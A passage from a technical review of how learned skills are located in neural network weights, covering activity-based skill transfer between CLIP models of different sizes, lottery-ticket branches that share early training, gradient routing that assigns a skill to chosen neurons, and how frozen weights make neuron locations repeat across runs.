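In a more recent study from the same group, *From Parameter Rebasin to Functional Transfer Across Heterogeneous Transformers*, Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026) transferred skills between a smaller and a larger CLIP model without moving weight changes. The models differ in width and number of layers, so most weights in one could not have an exact counterpart in the other.

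Their method, ARIADNE, treats a skill as a change in activity. It takes four steps:

1. Pair each block of layers in the target model with the block at about the same relative depth in the source model.
2. Run both base models on a small set of images and find the rotation that best aligns the activity of the paired blocks.
3. Measure how fine-tuning changed the source model's activity on these images, and rotate that change into the target's coordinates.
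4. Calculate a change to one weight matrix in each target block that produces roughly the same change in activity, with a penalty on large weight changes.

The rotation can compensate for rotated internal coordinates in the source model, which reordering can't. The best alignment would rotate by the opposite amount, and the desired change in the target would stay the same.

With ten batches of images, ARIADNE transferred skills from the smaller model to the larger one and raised the larger model's average accuracy over eight tasks from 73.9% to 84.5%. The better of two methods that transfer weight changes reached 77.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning of the larger model gives 94.6%, so ARIADNE closed about half of the gap and the weight-change method about 15%. For transfer from the larger model to the smaller one, ARIADNE closed 46% of the gap and the best weight-change method 4%.

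In the control experiments, the gain disappeared when a random rotation replaced the fitted one. Shifting every pair of blocks by one position reduced the gain by 0.2 to 2.2 points. Pairing the blocks in reverse order, so that early blocks matched late ones, removed about two-thirds of it. Matching blocks by approximate depth is evidently enough for the transfer, which agrees with the results for neurons and heads.

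This experiment shows that the target model can produce a similar change in activity with new weight changes of its own. It can't show that a skill has the same location in both models, because the researchers chose in advance which weight matrix to change in each block. It also doesn't test the effect of the seed, since the models differ in size and share a pretraining dataset. Applying the same method to two runs of one architecture that differ only in seed would show how much of a skill transfers between them.

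### Runs that branch from one checkpoint

Comparing weights by index makes much more sense for two branches of one run, because they inherit the same parts at the same indices. Researchers rely on this when they add or average the task vectors of models fine-tuned from the same base without first matching the models' parts.

How long two runs must share their training has to be found by experiment. Adnan and colleagues cite Nagarajan and Kolter, who in 2019 found linear mode connectivity between two networks trained from the same starting weights with different data orders. Adnan and colleagues also cite the 2020 work by Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues that introduced the term "linear mode connectivity", which found that tickets in even modestly sized networks require rewinding to a point after the start of training.

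The paper's figures suggest that a short period of shared training can be enough. The original ResNet20 ticket, with 90% of weights removed, reached 89.5% on CIFAR-10 when trained from the random start and 91.3% when trained from epoch 5. Rewinding to later points, up to epoch 100 of 200, added at most another 0.4 points. With the unchanged mask, network B reached 88.5% from the random start and only 88.7% from epoch 5, so the ticket's gain doesn't come just from more training before pruning. By epoch 5, network A had apparently settled enough for its own mask to fit, while B had settled into a different arrangement.

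Branches also behave more alike than independent runs. Adnan and colleagues trained the original ticket five times from the same rewound checkpoint, changing only the data order. On CIFAR-10, pairs of these networks disagreed on 3.5% of predictions, compared with 9.3% for networks with separate starting weights and masks. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 11.7% and 25.9%.

These results make branches well suited to studying whether fine-tuning puts a skill in consistent weights. The natural approach is to compare the task vectors of several fine-tuning seeds index by index. As with lottery tickets, this comparison needs a baseline from other tasks, because some weights may change a lot whatever the model learns, for instance because they belong to a layer with large gradients.

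### Training that assigns the location

A developer can choose before training where a network will learn a skill, instead of searching for the skill afterward. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a method that does this by controlling which training examples can change which parts of the network.

In ordinary training, the program calculates for each example how a small change in every neuron's output would affect the loss. It passes these gradients backward through the network to work out the weight changes. Gradient routing multiplies them by a mask that depends on the example. If h_j is the output of neuron j and L_i is the loss on example i, the program replaces

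∂L_i/∂h_j with α_ij · ∂L_i/∂h_j.

In most applications, α_ij is either 1, which lets the gradient through, or 0, which blocks it. The neuron's output is the same either way, so the mask affects only what the network learns from the example.

Suppose a layer has 100 neurons and a developer wants the network to learn French in the first ten. For French text, the mask is 1 for neurons 1 to 10 and 0 for the others, and for all other text it is 1 everywhere. French examples then never directly update the incoming weights of neurons 11 to 100 through this layer. Another run with the same masks and a new seed will have the same assigned region, because the developer chose it.

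This kind of repetition is not evidence that training would put French in those neurons without the assignment. The assignment breaks a condition of the exchangeability argument, because the training program no longer treats all neurons in the layer alike. Neurons within the assigned region are still interchangeable, so if one of the ten handles French verb endings, it should have the same index in two independent runs only about one time in ten.

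The ability may also spread outside the region. Text labeled as English can contain French quotations, which still train all 100 neurons. A mask on this layer's output also doesn't stop later layers from learning to use neurons 11 to 100 when they process French. Researchers should therefore measure how well the assignment works in each run. They could train several seeds, remove the first ten neurons from each model and test it on both French and English. Removing any ten neurons may do some damage, so they would need to run the same test on models trained without routing as a control.

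Freezing random weights, as Lim and colleagues do, also makes locations repeat, because training favors the neuron that can learn a feature with small trained weights. Bürgin and colleagues define a neuron's "realization cost" for a feature as the smallest size of trained weights with which the neuron can learn it.

An example shows how the cost determines the location. Suppose two inputs always have the same value, x, and a network needs one neuron that computes relu(3x) and another that computes relu(−3x). Each neuron has a trainable weight on the second input and a frozen weight on the first, which is 2 in neuron 1 and −2 in neuron 2.

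| Assignment | Trained weight in neuron 1 | Trained weight in neuron 2 | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 computes relu(3x) | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Neuron 1 computes relu(−3x) | −5 | 5 | 50 |

Both assignments give the same function, but the second needs much larger trained weights. Training that favors small weights will therefore tend to produce the first, whatever the seed. If both frozen weights were zero, each assignment would have a sum of 18, and the starting weights would determine which one training produces. The developer doesn't need to know which features the network will learn, but can't easily choose where a particular capability will go, as they could with gradient routing.
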